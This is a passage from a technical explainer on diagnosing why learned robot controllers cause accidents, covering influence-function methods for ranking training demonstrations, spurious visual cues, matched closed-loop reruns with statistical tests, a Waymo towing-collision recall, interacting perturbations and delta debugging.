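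$$\Psi(\hat z,z)=-\nabla_\theta f(\hat z;\theta)^{\mathsf T}\,H^{-1}\,\nabla_\theta \ell(z;\theta).$$

- $z$ is the training example, and $\ell(z;\theta)$ is the network's error on it. The gradient $\nabla_\theta\ell$ lists how that error changes as each weight in $\theta$ changes.
- $H$, the Hessian, records how sharply the average training error curves as the weights move. Its inverse gives more room to directions in which the weights can move without much increase in the error.
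- $\hat z$ is the case under investigation, and $f$ is the quantity to explain, such as the log-probability of the swing. The gradient $\nabla_\theta f$ lists how that quantity changes with each weight.
- The minus sign is there because training moves the weights in the direction that lowers the error.

To apply the formula to a small case, suppose a network has one weight, $\theta$, and three examples with targets 1, 2 and 6, and its error on each is the squared gap between $\theta$ and the target. Training sets $\theta$ to the mean, 3. If the quantity to explain is $\theta$ itself, its gradient is 1. The Hessian is 2, and the error gradient for the example with target 6 is $2(3-6)=-6$. The influence is therefore $-1\times\tfrac12\times(-6)=3$. Dividing by the number of examples and reversing the sign gives $-1$, so the formula predicts that removing this example would lower $\theta$ by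 1. Retraining without it would actually lower $\theta$ by 1.5, from 3 to the mean of 1 and 2.

With thousands of examples, the error in this toy case would be tiny. The formula is harder to apply to neural networks. It assumes that training has reached a proper minimum, which may not be true of them. A full Hessian for millions of weights is also far too large to compute, so researchers use compressed approximations of it.

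### From actions to success and failure

A robot's success depends on a long series of actions and on the physics between them, so a demonstration's influence on one action is not enough to explain it. *CUPID* (Agia, Sinha and colleagues, 2025) extends the formula to whole runs. It scores a success as $R=1$ and a failure as $R=-1$, then estimates how each demonstration affects the average score.

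The physics seems to stand in the way, because nobody has a formula for how the world responds to each action. But the probability of a run is a product of the controller's choices and the world's responses, and taking the logarithm turns the product into a sum. The world's responses do not depend on the network's weights, so they drop out of the gradient. What remains is

$$\Psi_\pi(\xi)=\mathbb E_{\tau}\!\left[\frac{R(\tau)}{T}\sum_{(s',a')\in\tau}\ \sum_{(s,a)\in\xi}\Psi_a\big((s',a'),(s,a)\big)\right].$$

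Here $\xi$ is a demonstration, $\tau$ is a run, and $T$ is the number of steps, which this version assumes is the same for every demonstration and run. $\Psi_a$ is the influence of one demonstrated step (action $a$ in state $s$) on the log-probability of one action $a'$ that the robot took in state $s'$. If a demonstration made the actions in failed runs more likely, those terms count against it.

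The researchers estimated the average from 100 runs in simulation and 25 on a real arm. The ranking of demonstrations settled after 25 to 50 runs in two simulated tasks and after 50 to 100 in a harder one. An accident investigator usually has only one harmful run, which is too few to estimate how a demonstration affects success in general. But one run is enough to compute the inner sums, which rank the demonstrations by how strongly they promoted the recorded actions.

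The main test of the scores was to retrain controllers on the highest-ranked demonstrations. In a simulated two-armed task, a version of CUPID that also scored the demonstrations' quality kept fewer than a third of 300 demonstrations, and the resulting controller did better than the published one. But in another task, removing almost any demonstration made the controller worse.

### A background colour that misled a robot

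One of the experiments with a real robot arm resembles an accident investigation. The robot had to pull a book from a shelf, horizontally if nothing lay on top of it and vertically if another book did. The demonstrations included both movements equally often, but most of the horizontal pulls were in front of a white background. In tests with that background, the robot often pulled horizontally even when another book lay on top, and that book fell. It succeeded in 44 per cent of runs.

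A rival method, Demo-SCORE, trains classifiers to distinguish states in failed runs from states in successful ones. It appeared to wrongly attribute these failures to the stacked book, an easy error because a stacked book is in view every time the robot fails in this way. CUPID instead gave low scores to demonstrations of horizontal pulls against a white background. After Agia and colleagues filtered the data by these scores and retrained the controller, it succeeded in 84 per cent of runs.

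With 25 runs of each controller, the gain of 40 percentage points has a 95 per cent range of roughly 16 to 64 points, so the improvement is real even if its size is uncertain. The evidence that the controller responded to the background is less direct, because the researchers kept the background white throughout the tests and did not report running the original controller at the same shelf with another colour behind it. They also knew what to look for, because they had built the false association into the data. CUPID ranks demonstrations, so in a real investigation somebody would have to notice that the low-ranked ones shared a background.

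### What the 2026 successors change

The original method was practical for small controllers of about 24 million weights. In *ATHENA*, Xu, Wang and colleagues (2026) made it work for π0, a controller with 3.3 billion weights that they trained on 50 tasks at once. They compress each layer's gradient before assembling it in full, and keep only the strongest patterns when approximating the Hessian. For 2,500 demonstrations, this cut the computation from about 8,055 GPU hours to 26.

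They also found that scores from different tasks are not directly comparable. When they ranked 720 real-robot demonstrations in a single list and kept two-thirds, the selection included 115 of the 120 for picking up fruit but only 13 of the 120 for stacking bowls. ATHENA therefore ranks each demonstration once by its effect on its own task and once by its effect on the other tasks, then combines the two ranks.

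In one of the real-robot tasks used to test ATHENA, a false association in the demonstrations can lead to a collision. In half of the demonstrations, the robot dragged a box across a dark tablecloth with stray objects around and no obstacle. In another third, it lifted the box past an obstacle on a light cloth without stray objects. Only the remaining sixth had both stray objects and an obstacle. In tests, the controller could drag the box into an obstacle, apparently because of the cloth or the stray objects. Selecting the training data with ATHENA raised the success rate from 52 to 74 per cent.

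*TUCO* (Zhu, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) was designed for choosing simulated demonstrations, but it changes CUPID's method in a way that suits accident investigation better. CUPID adds up a demonstration's effects on all the runs, whereas TUCO first stores each effect separately in a matrix, with a row for every run and a column for every demonstration. Suppose two runs failed, and the first was the accident. One demonstration has an influence of 4 on the first run and 0 on the second, while another has 2 on both. CUPID would give the two demonstrations the same total, but the matrix shows that the first demonstration had twice the influence on the accident.

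Zhu and colleagues report that their selections improved results on three real-robot tasks by 35 to 80 percentage points over training on all the simulated data. But for those tasks they scored demonstrations only against successful real runs, so the gains do not show how well the matrix explains a failure. All three methods were built to improve controllers, though Agia also presents influence functions in his dissertation as a way to diagnose failures after deployment. A better controller is only indirect evidence that a diagnosis was right.

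### When the stimulus has no training examples

Influence functions can rank only examples that are in the training data. No demonstration in the warehouse data contains foil, so the ranking cannot trace the controller's response to a demonstration with foil. It can still show which demonstrations the controller extrapolated from, because the demonstrations shaped the weights that processed the foil.

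Suppose that 16 of the 20 demonstrations that most promoted the swing show the robot reaching for a shiny package, and that only 5 per cent of all the demonstrations include a shiny object. A random 20 would include about one. The excess would suggest that the controller processed the foil much as it processes shiny packaging. But the 20 demonstrations might also share an aisle, and any ranking puts some demonstrations at the top, even if their influence was small. Investigators should also rank the demonstrations for uneventful moments in that aisle. If the same ones rank highest, they reveal little about the accident.

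Agia and colleagues report a real case of this kind, in which a robot had to tuck a recycling bin under a shelf-like cover. Two-thirds of the demonstrations slid the bin, and the rest picked it up and moved it first. They then changed how the mass was distributed inside the bin, a change the robot could not perceive. The controller slid the bin every time and always failed. Using CUPID, they traced the failures to the sliding demonstrations. After they retrained the controller on a better selection of demonstrations, the robot succeeded in 84 to 88 per cent of runs.

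The sliding demonstrations were all successful, and none involved the altered bin. The ranking explained why the robot slid the bin, but it could not show that somebody had changed the bin's mass, because the change caused harm through the physics and not through the controller's inputs. An investigator who had only the ranking might have called sliding a bad habit and never weighed the bin.

### When a familiar cue is responsible

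The shelf and tablecloth experiments show that a controller can go wrong by following something it saw often in training. Fang, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *When Vision Overrides Language*, found the same problem on a larger scale in controllers that take written instructions. They first removed the instruction from a standard set of simulated tasks:

| Controller | Success with instruction | Success without instruction |
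|---|---|---|
| OpenVLA-OFT | 97.1% | 69.1% |
| π0.5 | 96.9% | 51.7% |
| π0 | 94.2% | 18.5% |

In many of these tasks, the scene alone is enough to show what the robot should do, so success without an instruction is not in itself a fault. In the group where several tasks share the same scene, the success rate without an instruction fell to 10 per cent or less.

The more telling test kept the familiar scenes but gave the robot a different instruction that it could have carried out. OpenVLA-OFT completed the new task in 0.4 per cent of runs and the old one in 78.6 per cent. π0.5 completed the new task in 13.2 per cent and the old one in 60.9 per cent. Even if the new tasks were harder, difficulty alone would not make a robot complete the old task instead.

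Some of the new instructions involved objects that were absent from the controllers' final stage of training. π0.5 completed those tasks in 6.9 per cent of runs and the old task in 69.6 per cent. An investigator comparing such a run with the training data would find an unfamiliar object in view and might well blame it, even though the robot was carrying out a routine it had learned from familiar parts of the scene.

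Fang and colleagues then removed the object used in the old task and kept the new instructions. Averaged over the three controllers, success at the new tasks doubled from 20 to 40 per cent. Removing an object can also make a task easier by leaving more room, so this does not prove that the controllers had failed only because they were responding to the object. Still, the improvement and the high rate at which the robots completed the old tasks give good reason to suspect that the familiar object was a trigger.

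Their proposed remedy also suggests a diagnostic. They run the controller with and without the instruction and amplify the difference:

$$a=a_{\text{without}}+\omega\,(a_{\text{with}}-a_{\text{without}}).$$

A value of $\omega$ above 1 gives the instruction more weight. With a separately trained vision-only network supplying $a_{\text{without}}$, π0.5's success at the new tasks rose from 13.2 to 21.7 per cent, and the share of runs in which it completed the old task fell from 60.9 to 36.2 per cent. Investigators could calculate the bracketed difference from an incident's recorded inputs. If the difference is close to zero just before the harmful movement, the instruction probably had little effect at that moment. An empty instruction may itself be unfamiliar to the controller, so they should also try a few other instructions.

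### Testing each suspect

These methods nominate suspects, and each kind of suspect needs its own follow-up:

| Suspect | Test |
|---|---|
| A region highlighted by a saliency map | Redraw the map with scrambled weights. If the highlight disappears, replace the region in the recorded image with ordinary background and replay it. |
| An unusually active feature | Set the feature to its usual value during a replay and compare the outputs. Then check whether it becomes less active when the foil is edited out of the image. |
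| A group of influential demonstrations | Retrain several times without them, and several times without an equally large random group. |
| A familiar cue | Replace the cue and leave the unfamiliar object in place. |
| A neglected instruction | Keep the scene and change the instruction. |

The random group is necessary because removing data can help by accident. In Xu and colleagues' simulated tests, even discarding demonstrations at random brought some improvement. Retraining also produces a different network, so it can show that the demonstrations encourage this kind of swing, but not exactly how the original network produced that swing.

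Only a closed-loop rerun can show whether removing a suspected trigger would have kept the robot inside its zone, but the list of suspected triggers helps investigators choose what to vary in the rerun. If the saliency map highlights the foil, the active features concern reaching for packages, and the influential demonstrations show shiny packaging, the obvious hypothesis is that the controller treated the foil as a package. Investigators could then rerun the event with a matte sheet of the same size in place of the foil, then again with the worker holding an ordinary shiny package.

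## Removing one feature and rerunning the event

If the warehouse controller swung the arm because it treated the foil sheet as a shiny package, removing the foil should keep the robot inside its zone. Investigators test this with closed-loop reruns, in which each action changes what the robot senses next.

### The procedure

1. Reproduce the incident. Rebuild the scene with the foil and the low sun, run the controller, and check that the robot leaves its zone much as it did in the recordings.
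2. Decide what counts as a harmful run before comparing anything.
3. Remove the foil and change nothing else.
4. Give each run without foil the same starting state and random seed as one of the runs with foil.
5. Repeat from many starting states and seeds, then compare how often the robot leaves its zone.

If the robot leaves its zone in only 2 of 20 reproductions, the rebuilt scene is probably missing something important, and the rate is already so low that removing the foil can hardly reduce it.

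Investigators need several starting states even if they have saved the seed, because they know the original state only approximately. If the logs give the robot's position to within 2 centimetres, the starting positions should cover that range. Lasting properties, such as a worn wheel or the weight of a load, should stay the same in every run. *WhatIf* (2026) makes a similar distinction. When a robot retries a failed task, its planner keeps the estimated mass and friction but draws new values for temporary disturbances.

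Wang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *RoboCasa-Shift*, checked that their simulated reruns matched by comparing a fingerprint of the simulator's state before each change and by running the controller repeatedly from the same start. The controller's actions differed from run to run until they fixed the random seed, which they set once at the start of each run, not at every step.

In the insertion test, investigators instead add the foil to an ordinary scene in which the robot reliably stays in its zone. They then compare matched runs with and without the foil.

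### Needed or enough

A removal test shows whether the foil was needed, given everything else in the accident scene. To find out whether the foil is enough to cause the harmful action in an otherwise ordinary scene, investigators need an insertion test. If removing the foil stops the exits but adding it at midday causes none, the foil must have acted together with something else in the accident scene, such as the low sun. If adding it does cause exits, investigators still need the removal test, because something else could have caused the exit during the accident.

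Removing a feature can miss a real cause when a backup produces the same harm. *From Concepts to Actual Causes* (Ko, 2026) gives a toy example about components inside a controller, but the reasoning also applies to features of a scene. A robot drives at 1 metre per second toward a person 2 metres away, and coming within 0.3 metres counts as an incident. One component detects the person and should brake, a second (the suppressor) blocks the braking, and a third speeds the robot up whenever its speed falls below 1 metre per second. The robot comes too close after 1.7 seconds.

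Switching off the suppressor makes the brakes work, but the third component, the drive, then counteracts them. Braking reduces speed by 2 metres per second every second, while the drive adds $4(1-v)$ at speed $v$. The two balance at 0.5 metres per second, so the robot still comes too close, after 3.3 seconds. A simple removal test would therefore fail to identify the suppressor as the trigger, even though it stopped the robot from braking. Ko proposes repeating the removal while holding possible backups at the values they had in the incident. The drive was idle then, and if it stays idle the robot brakes in time.

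Investigators also have to judge the whole run. If they switch off the suppressor for the first step only, that step's output changes to full braking, but the incident still happens, just 0.1 seconds later. An open-loop replay would show the large change in output but not the outcome. The method depends on an accurate simulator, and Ko has not tested it on a real controller.

### The warehouse results

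With the foil and the low sun, the robot leaves its zone in 16 of 20 runs. With the foil removed, it leaves in 1 of 20. Wilson's method gives 95 per cent confidence intervals of 58 to 92 per cent with the foil and 1 to 24 per cent without it. The difference is 75 percentage points, with an interval of roughly 46 to 88.

Fisher's exact test gives the chance of so lopsided a result if the foil made no difference. In that case the same 17 runs would have ended in an exit anyway, and only luck would have put 16 of them in the group with foil. The chance that 16 or all 17 exits fall in that group is

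$$\frac{\binom{20}{16}\binom{20}{1}+\binom{20}{17}\binom{20}{0}}{\binom{40}{17}}\approx 1.1\times 10^{-6}.$$

Counting equally lopsided results in the other direction doubles this to about 2 in a million.

Fisher's test treats the 40 runs as independent, but matched runs share a start and a seed. The exact version of McNemar's test allows for this. It ignores pairs in which both runs ended the same way and asks whether the remaining pairs split more unevenly than coin tosses would. The warehouse totals allow two possibilities:

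| Pairs in which only the run with foil left the zone | Pairs in which only the run without foil left it | Two-sided p-value |
|---|---|---|
| 15 | 0 | 0.00006 |
| 16 | 1 | 0.0003 |

Chance is a poor explanation in both cases. When the effect is smaller, the strength of the evidence can depend on how many pairs changed in each direction. Suppose removing a feature reduces the exits from 16 to 10. If six pairs changed, all in the same direction, McNemar's test gives $p=0.03$. If ten pairs changed one way and four the other, the totals are the same but $p=0.18$. Investigators should therefore publish the number of pairs with each combination of outcomes as well as the totals.

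To plan the number of runs, investigators can use an approximation for unpaired groups:

$$n\approx 7.84\,\frac{p_1(1-p_1)+p_2(1-p_2)}{(p_1-p_2)^2}.$$

Here $p_1$ and $p_2$ are the two rates, and $n$ is the number of runs each group needs for an 80 per cent chance of detecting the difference at the usual 5 per cent significance level. Detecting a fall from 80 to 40 per cent takes about 20 runs per group, and detecting a fall from 80 to 60 per cent takes about 80. Pairing can reduce these numbers if some starting states are much more dangerous than others.

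More runs reduce the uncertainty due to chance, but they cannot correct a badly rebuilt scene. The robot stayed in its zone in four runs with the foil and left it in one run without the foil, so the foil made an exit far more likely but did not guarantee it. Finding the probability that the foil caused this particular accident requires a further calculation.

### A familiar object in the same place

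Removing the foil also uncovers the worker's body, empties the worker's hands and gives the robot arm more room. Any of these changes could keep the robot in its zone. Investigators should run a third set of trials in which the worker holds a familiar object of the same size in the same position. A matte cardboard sheet would work if the demonstrations include such sheets.

If the robot still leaves its zone in about 16 of 20 runs, the foil's novelty does not explain the accident. Any large sheet in that place might cause it, perhaps by hiding the worker from the camera. If the robot leaves in only about 1 of 20 runs, some property of the foil matters, such as its shine. To separate shine from novelty, investigators can rerun the event with a shiny package of the same size that was common in training. If the arm also leaves the zone then, the robot is repeating a response it learned from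 familiar objects, and novelty is not needed to explain the swing.

Ko notes that if investigators put a replacement value into the network that no real scene could produce, the harmful action may stop only because that value disrupted the controller. A familiar substitute also avoids this problem.

### Edited images, simulation or re-enactment

| Method | What it preserves | False results it can produce |
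|---|---|---|
| Editing recorded images | The real camera picture outside the edited area | Traces of the edit change the output, or the output changes but the robot would have left its zone anyway |
| Simulation | The starting state, the seed and the effect of each action on later inputs | A simulator that renders foil without glare clears the foil, or artificial-looking images disturb the controller |
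| Physical re-enactment | Real light, cameras, motors and contact | The sun or the starting position changes between runs, and the investigators credit the foil |

Editing is the quickest method. Investigators need only the recordings and the network, but the test is open-loop. Zhang, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Embodied Interpretability*, used it on π0.5, covering random parts of each image with a blurred copy and measuring how much the action changed:

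$$\tilde V_k=m_k\odot V+(1-m_k)\odot V_{\text{blur}},\qquad \delta_k=\lVert \pi(\tilde V_k)-\pi(V)\rVert^2 .$$

Here $V$ is the image and $m_k$ is a random pattern of ones and zeros that keeps some parts sharp and blurs the rest. A part gets a high score if the action $\pi$ changes a lot when that part is blurred. With 100 patterns, the calculation took about 5 seconds per moment. The robot succeeded less often in tasks where more of the highest-scoring parts lay in irrelevant background. The correlation was −0.77, the strongest among the five versions of the measure tested.

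That correlation suggests the scores measure something real about the controller. But Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that the method can mislead when several different actions would be reasonable, such as passing an obstacle on either side. Blurring is also a poor way to remove foil, because a large bright reflection stays bright.

A black patch is worse, because it can cause failures by itself, as it did in Mahato and Ren's experiment. If investigators blacked out the foil and the arm stopped swinging, they would not know whether hiding the foil or adding the patch had stopped it.

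Image-editing software can fill the gap with realistic background, but it is imperfect too. For this reason, *Run-time Observation Interventions Make Vision-Language-Action Models More Visually Robust* (2024) recommends minimal edits. In *Predictive Red Teaming* (2025), Majumdar, Sharma and colleagues used a generative model to change the lighting, the table's colour or height, or the objects in view. The model produced four versions of each picture, and a second model chose the best or rejected them all.

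They then predicted two controllers' success rates under twelve changes by measuring how far the edited images lay from the training images in each controller's embedding. Compared with the results of more than 500 physical trials, the predictions were off by an average of 10 percentage points for one controller and 19 for the other. Predictions based on real photographs of the changed scenes were off by 20 and 21 points, though they used only about a fifth as many images. Editing was therefore probably not the main source of error.

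These results support using edited images to choose which physical tests to run. They give weaker support for a removal test, because Majumdar and colleagues edited only the first image of each run and predicted average success rates. Majumdar and colleagues also found that lighting edits left shadows unchanged, and that an object added to the overhead and wrist images did not have the same shape in both. If the same software removed a foil sheet, it might leave the sheet's glare on the floor or leave the sheet visible in a second camera's image.

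A sham edit can expose traces left by editing. Investigators remove the foil from the image, paint the original pixels back with the same software, and replay the result. They also edit an equally large patch of plain wall. If either edit changes the swing, the editing itself affects the controller.

Simulation lets investigators follow the whole run and repeat it from exactly the same starting conditions. But building a simulation that looks right to a camera-based controller can take months, according to Majumdar and colleagues. For the warehouse, investigators would have to compare the simulated glare with photographs of real foil in low sun. They would also need to run the robot in an ordinary simulated scene, because if it leaves its zone there, it may be reacting to the simulator's artificial images.

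Some simulators are neural networks trained to predict what will happen after each action. *World Models Dream of Success* (2026) shows that these simulators can overestimate a robot's chance of success. That bias could make removing a feature look effective when it was not. Unfamiliar objects can also disturb their predictions, so a simulator trained without examples of foil is a poor way to test what foil does. *Reimagination with Test-time Observation Interventions* (2025) tries to reduce this problem.

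Physical re-enactment avoids artificial images and physics but gives investigators less control. Forty runs at three minutes each take two hours, during which the sun moves about 30 degrees. If investigators did all the runs with foil first, the light would differ between those runs and the ones without foil. They should randomize the order and do the runs within a short period on each of several days, or use a fixed lamp after checking that it produces the same glare.

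A dummy has to replace the worker for safety, but a stationary dummy could make the scene look safer than it was if the worker's movement contributed to the accident. The method also depends on the suspected cause. Majumdar and colleagues point out that image editing cannot reveal a hidden change, such as a change in an object's mass, so investigators would need a simulation or a physical test to identify the altered recycling bin that made Agia's robot fail.

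### How often one change causes failure

Two simulated benchmarks suggest which changes are dangerous. In both, as in an insertion test, the researchers add one change to an ordinary run and keep the task and starting state the same.

*LIBERO-MOR* (Chen, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested seven controllers on 40 household tasks. It applied 22 changes, each at three strengths, with five starts per task. Each controller made 13,200 changed runs and 200 ordinary ones, for a total of 93,800 runs across all seven. The controllers succeeded in 79 to 97 per cent of ordinary runs and in 40 to 63 per cent of changed ones.

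To compare changes, they divided each controller's success rate under a change by its ordinary success rate, then averaged over the controllers. The five most damaging changes and the least damaging one were:

| Change | Average share of ordinary success retained | Range across controllers |
|---|---|---|
| Covering 10 to 40 per cent of the image | 33% | 23–44% |
| Errors in the reported position of the gripper | 39% | 29–51% |
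| Motion blur | 46% | 2–69% |
| Delaying actions by 1 to 5 steps | 48% | 42–59% |
| Adding irrelevant clauses to the instruction | 49% | 0.4–72% |
| Adding 1 to 5 irrelevant objects | 78% | not given here |

The last row shows why investigators should not blame an object just because it looks out of place. Irrelevant objects did the least damage of all 22 changes. A delay or an error in the gripper's reported position did much more, though neither appears in a photograph of the scene. The wide ranges show that controllers can react quite differently to the same change. Irrelevant clauses in the instruction made two of the controllers fail almost every time, while the other five kept at least 60 per cent of their ordinary success rate. Investigators should therefore test the controller that was involved in the accident.

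Chen and colleagues recorded only whether each run succeeded. Their averages also combine runs that a change spoiled with runs that it rescued. Wang and colleagues counted the two kinds separately in *RoboCasa-Shift* and recorded how far the robot got. They tested Nvidia's GR00T N1.5 controller on four long kitchen tasks, such as washing lettuce and stacking bowls in a cabinet. Each task had 20 starts, and they ran each start once unchanged and once under each of 12 conditions, for a total of 1,040 runs. The robot succeeded in 59 of the 80 unchanged runs.

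In the table below, each cell gives the results for mild, medium and strong versions of a change. The last column covers only the runs that changed from success to failure.

| Change | Success became failure, out of 80 pairs | Failure became success, out of 80 pairs | Failed before the first milestone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Blurred images | 22 / 44 / 59 | 7 / 3 / 0 | 36% / 59% / 100% |
| Robot's starting position | 14 / 19 / 24 | 8 / 7 / 3 | 14% / 32% / 33% |
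| Camera angle | 4 / 21 / 18 | 4 / 6 / 7 | 25% / 19% / 28% |
| Dimmer lighting | 7 / 5 / 10 | 6 / 7 / 8 | 0% / 40% / 50% |

Strong blur turned every success into a failure. The mildest change of camera angle did not change the success rate, but it did change the outcome in 8 of the 80 pairs. Four successes became failures, and four failures became successes. An investigator who compared only the totals would have concluded that the camera angle had no effect on any run.

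The lighting results show why a single rerun proves little. Dimming the lights had no clear effect on the overall success rate, but 6 of the 21 runs that had failed succeeded when rerun with the mildest dimming. Investigators who had rerun only one of those six might have named the bright light as the trigger. If a feature matters, changing it should turn many more failures into successes than successes into failures, or the reverse.

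The milestones are steps such as turning on the tap or putting a pan in the sink. Mild blur and the medium change of camera angle each lowered the success rate by 19 percentage points, but blur tended to stop the robot earlier. Of the failures that mild blur caused, 36 per cent came before the first milestone, compared with 19 per cent for the camera angle. With strong blur, the robot did not reach the first milestone in any of the 59 runs.

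A missed milestone locates the failure only roughly, because the robot may have made the decisive error well before the step it failed to complete. Wang and colleagues do not claim to identify that moment. They could also study only one controller, because two others succeeded in just 1 and 2 of 40 unchanged runs. These results, like those of *LIBERO-MOR*, all come from simulation.

### Two Waymo cars and one towed truck

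Sometimes an event repeats on the road without anyone staging it. On 11 December 2023 in Phoenix, a tow truck was pulling a pickup backwards while driving straight along a shared center turn lane. The pickup stuck out at an angle into the next lane, where a driverless Waymo car came up from behind and hit it. The tow truck kept going, and a few minutes later a second Waymo car hit the same pickup. According to Waymo's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 24E-013* (2024), both contacts were at low relative speed and nobody was hurt.

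A fault in one car is unlikely to explain both collisions, because the cars had separate sensors, computers and brakes. A random software error is also unlikely. If the software mishandled one encounter in a thousand at random, it would mishandle two in a row about once in a million pairs. The cars shared the scene and the software, so the scene probably contained something that the software handled badly. The accounts do not include the number of other Waymo cars, if any, that passed the truck safely, so nobody outside the company can calculate how often the scene led to a collision.

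The second collision does not show which feature was responsible, because both cars met the same combination. The pickup was under tow, faced backwards, stood at an angle to the tow truck, and straddled two lanes. The tow truck was also driving straight along a turning lane. More collisions with the same combination would not have separated the effects of these features.

Official descriptions of the fault differ in this respect. Waymo's *Voluntary recall of our previous software* (2024) attributes it to a "persistent orientation mismatch" between the two vehicles, which led the car to mispredict the pickup's motion. The company's recall report describes a narrower case: a towed vehicle whose rearmost wheels are turned, so that it stays at an angle and does not follow in the tow truck's path. NHTSA's summary mentions only "a towed vehicle".

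The regulator's wording is probably too broad, because Waymo's cars had driven more than 10 million driverless miles by February 2024 and must have met many vehicles being towed normally. Waymo's explanation is more plausible, and its engineers had the logs. But neither of Waymo's accounts describes a test that changed one feature at a time or specifies how much of the prediction software was learned. The recall report marks the cause "NR", for "not reported".

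Simulated reruns could separate the features:

- Keep the pickup under tow and facing backwards, but line it up behind the tow truck. If the collisions stop, the angle or the intrusion into the next lane was needed.
- Keep the angle and the position, but turn the pickup to face forwards. If the collisions continue, the reversed orientation was not needed.
- Replace the pickup with an ordinary trailer at the same angle and in the same position. If the collisions continue, the software's difficulty was not specific to towed pickups.
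- Keep the pickup's shape and path, but delete the tow truck. If the collisions stop, the software's response depended on the tow truck.

These features are hard to vary separately on a real road. Towing a pickup backwards puts its steerable front wheels at the rear, where they can push the vehicle out to one side if they are turned. The reversed orientation therefore probably helped to produce the angle. A simulator can vary them separately, but some of the resulting scenes would be ones a car is unlikely to meet, and the software might mishandle them for reasons unrelated to the crash.

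Waymo began installing a software fix on 20 December, nine days after the collisions, and finished updating its cars on 12 January. A fix that works on the original scene does not identify the trigger, because software that kept a greater distance from every tow truck would also have prevented both collisions.

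## When several features acted together

With the foil and the low sun, the warehouse robot left its zone in 16 of 20 runs, and with the foil removed it left in 1 of 20. All 40 of those runs took place in low sun, so they do not show what the sun contributed. To find out, investigators need two more sets of 20 runs, one with the foil under ordinary light and one with neither feature:

| | Ordinary light | Low sun |
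|---|---|---|
| No foil | 0 of 20 | 1 of 20 |
| Foil | 3 of 20 | 16 of 20 |

Removing only the foil cuts the exit rate from 80 to 5 per cent, and removing only the sun cuts it to 15 per cent. An investigator who ran only one of these tests could reasonably call the removed feature the trigger. The reductions of 75 and 65 percentage points add up to 140, although there are only 80 points to explain, because most of the exits needed both features and both reductions include all of those exits.

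The part that belongs to the combination is what remains after subtracting the effect of each feature alone:

$$0.80-0.15-0.05=0.60.$$

Here the robot never left its zone when neither feature was present. If it sometimes had, investigators would add that rate back, because the subtraction would have removed it twice. With 20 runs in each set, the 95 per cent interval for the excess is roughly 35 to 85 percentage points, so the combination clearly matters, though the size of its effect is uncertain. Camera glare would explain the pattern.

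If two features are unrelated hazards, adding their separate effects overstates the expected exit rate. If the foil and the sun were unrelated, the robot would avoid both with probability $0.85\times0.95$, and the expected exit rate would be 19 per cent instead of 20. The difference hardly matters here, but it matters a lot when each effect is large. Suppose that each of two unrelated features alone causes exits in 60 per cent of runs. Together they would cause exits in 84 per cent, since $1-0.4\times0.4=0.84$. Subtracting the sum of the separate effects would then give an excess of −36 points and wrongly suggest that the features interfere with each other.

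### Six changes at once

Testing every combination of two features takes four sets of runs, but with six features it takes 64 sets, or 1,280 runs at 20 per set. Testing the features one at a time and predicting what they do together would take far fewer runs.

Sawada and Kasahara (2026), in *Beyond Single-Axis Testing*, measured how well such predictions work. Their benchmark, LIBERO-CTRL, has 40 simulated household tasks with ten starting states each. It varies the camera's position, the lighting, the robot's starting pose, the image quality, the accuracy of the robot's movements and the wording of the instruction, each at three strengths. At the strongest, the camera can move up to 28 degrees around the scene, and the robot's response can lag by up to 130 milliseconds. The researchers ran six controllers that take written instructions from each of the 400 starting states, once under each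 change alone and once under all six together. Each change had the same values in the combined run as it had alone.

Success rates alone are a poor basis for prediction because they don't show which starts failed. If each of two changes causes failure on a quarter of the starts, 75 per cent of starts survive both changes when the failures fall on the same starts, but only 50 per cent do when the failures don't overlap. Multiplying the two success rates gives 56 per cent. In five of the six controllers, failures under different changes tended to fall on the same starts. When the changes were mild and applied one at a time, the share of starts that OpenVLA-OFT survived under all six was 4.6 percentage points higher than the product of its success rates.

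Knowing which starts the robot succeeds from under each change alone is not enough to tell what happens when the changes are combined. Sawada and Kasahara call it an emergent failure when the robot succeeds under each of the six changes alone but fails under all six together. In a compensated success, the robot fails under at least one change alone but succeeds under all six together.

| Controller and strength | Emergent failures | Compensated successes | Net change in points (95% interval) |
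|---|---|---|---|
| OpenVLA-OFT, medium | 13.5% | 13.75% | +0.25 (−6.0 to +6.5) |
| UniVLA, mild | 16.5% | 12.5% | −4.0 (−10.0 to +2.25) |
| π0.5, medium | 20.25% | 13.25% | −7.0 (−13.5 to −0.5) |
| VLA-JEPA, medium | 22.75% | 11.75% | −11.0 (−19.5 to −2.75) |

For OpenVLA-OFT, the results of the single changes predicted the combined success rate almost perfectly, but the prediction was wrong for 109 of the 400 individual starts. An accurate average helps little when an investigator has to explain one accident. With mild changes, VLA-JEPA failed under the combination in only 52 of 400 runs, but in 39 of those it had succeeded under each change alone. Investigators who tested one feature at a time would have ruled out all six features in those 39 runs.

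Chance may account for some of the changed outcomes. A controller that succeeds in 95 per cent of runs whatever the conditions would succeed in all six separate runs only 73.5 per cent of the time. About 29 per cent of starts would then show an emergent failure or a compensated success, even though the changes had no effect. Sawada and Kasahara repeated every run for the three controllers that draw random numbers, and the rates of both outcomes moved by less than 3 points. They take this as evidence that chance does not explain the pattern. But chance alone would also produce steady rates, so repeating the runs does not show how many starts changed outcome because of the combination.

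The net change is better evidence. The robot has six chances to fail in the separate runs and only one in the combined run, so luck tends to make success under the combination more common than success in all six separate runs. VLA-JEPA's result went 11 points in the opposite direction, and the imbalance persisted in the repeat. For π0.5, the net loss shrank from 7 points to 3, so that effect is less certain.

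The combined runs always included all six changes, so they do not show which pair or trio was responsible. They also show little about a controller that already fails under one change. Rewording the instruction alone made PredVLA, the smallest of the six controllers, fail almost every time, so adding the other changes could hardly make it worse.

In a compensated success, one feature offsets another that would otherwise make the robot fail, so removing the first can cause a failure. If a rerun fails after investigators remove a feature, they may still have rebuilt the scene accurately.

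### Shrinking a long list of differences

An incident usually differs from uneventful runs in far more than two ways. Delta debugging, which the computer scientist Andreas Zeller devised in the late 1990s to find which of many changes had broken a program, can cut a long list of differences to a short one:

1. Confirm that the robot leaves its zone with all the differences present and stays inside with none of them.
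2. Split the list into halves and test each half alone. If one half is enough to cause the exit, discard the other and repeat this step.
3. If neither half is enough, split the list into smaller groups. Test each group alone, then test the whole list without each group in turn.
4. If one group alone causes the exit, keep only that group and return to step 2. If the exit still happens without a group, discard that group and continue with the rest.
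5. If no group can go, split more finely. Stop when the groups are single differences and removing any one of them prevents the exit.

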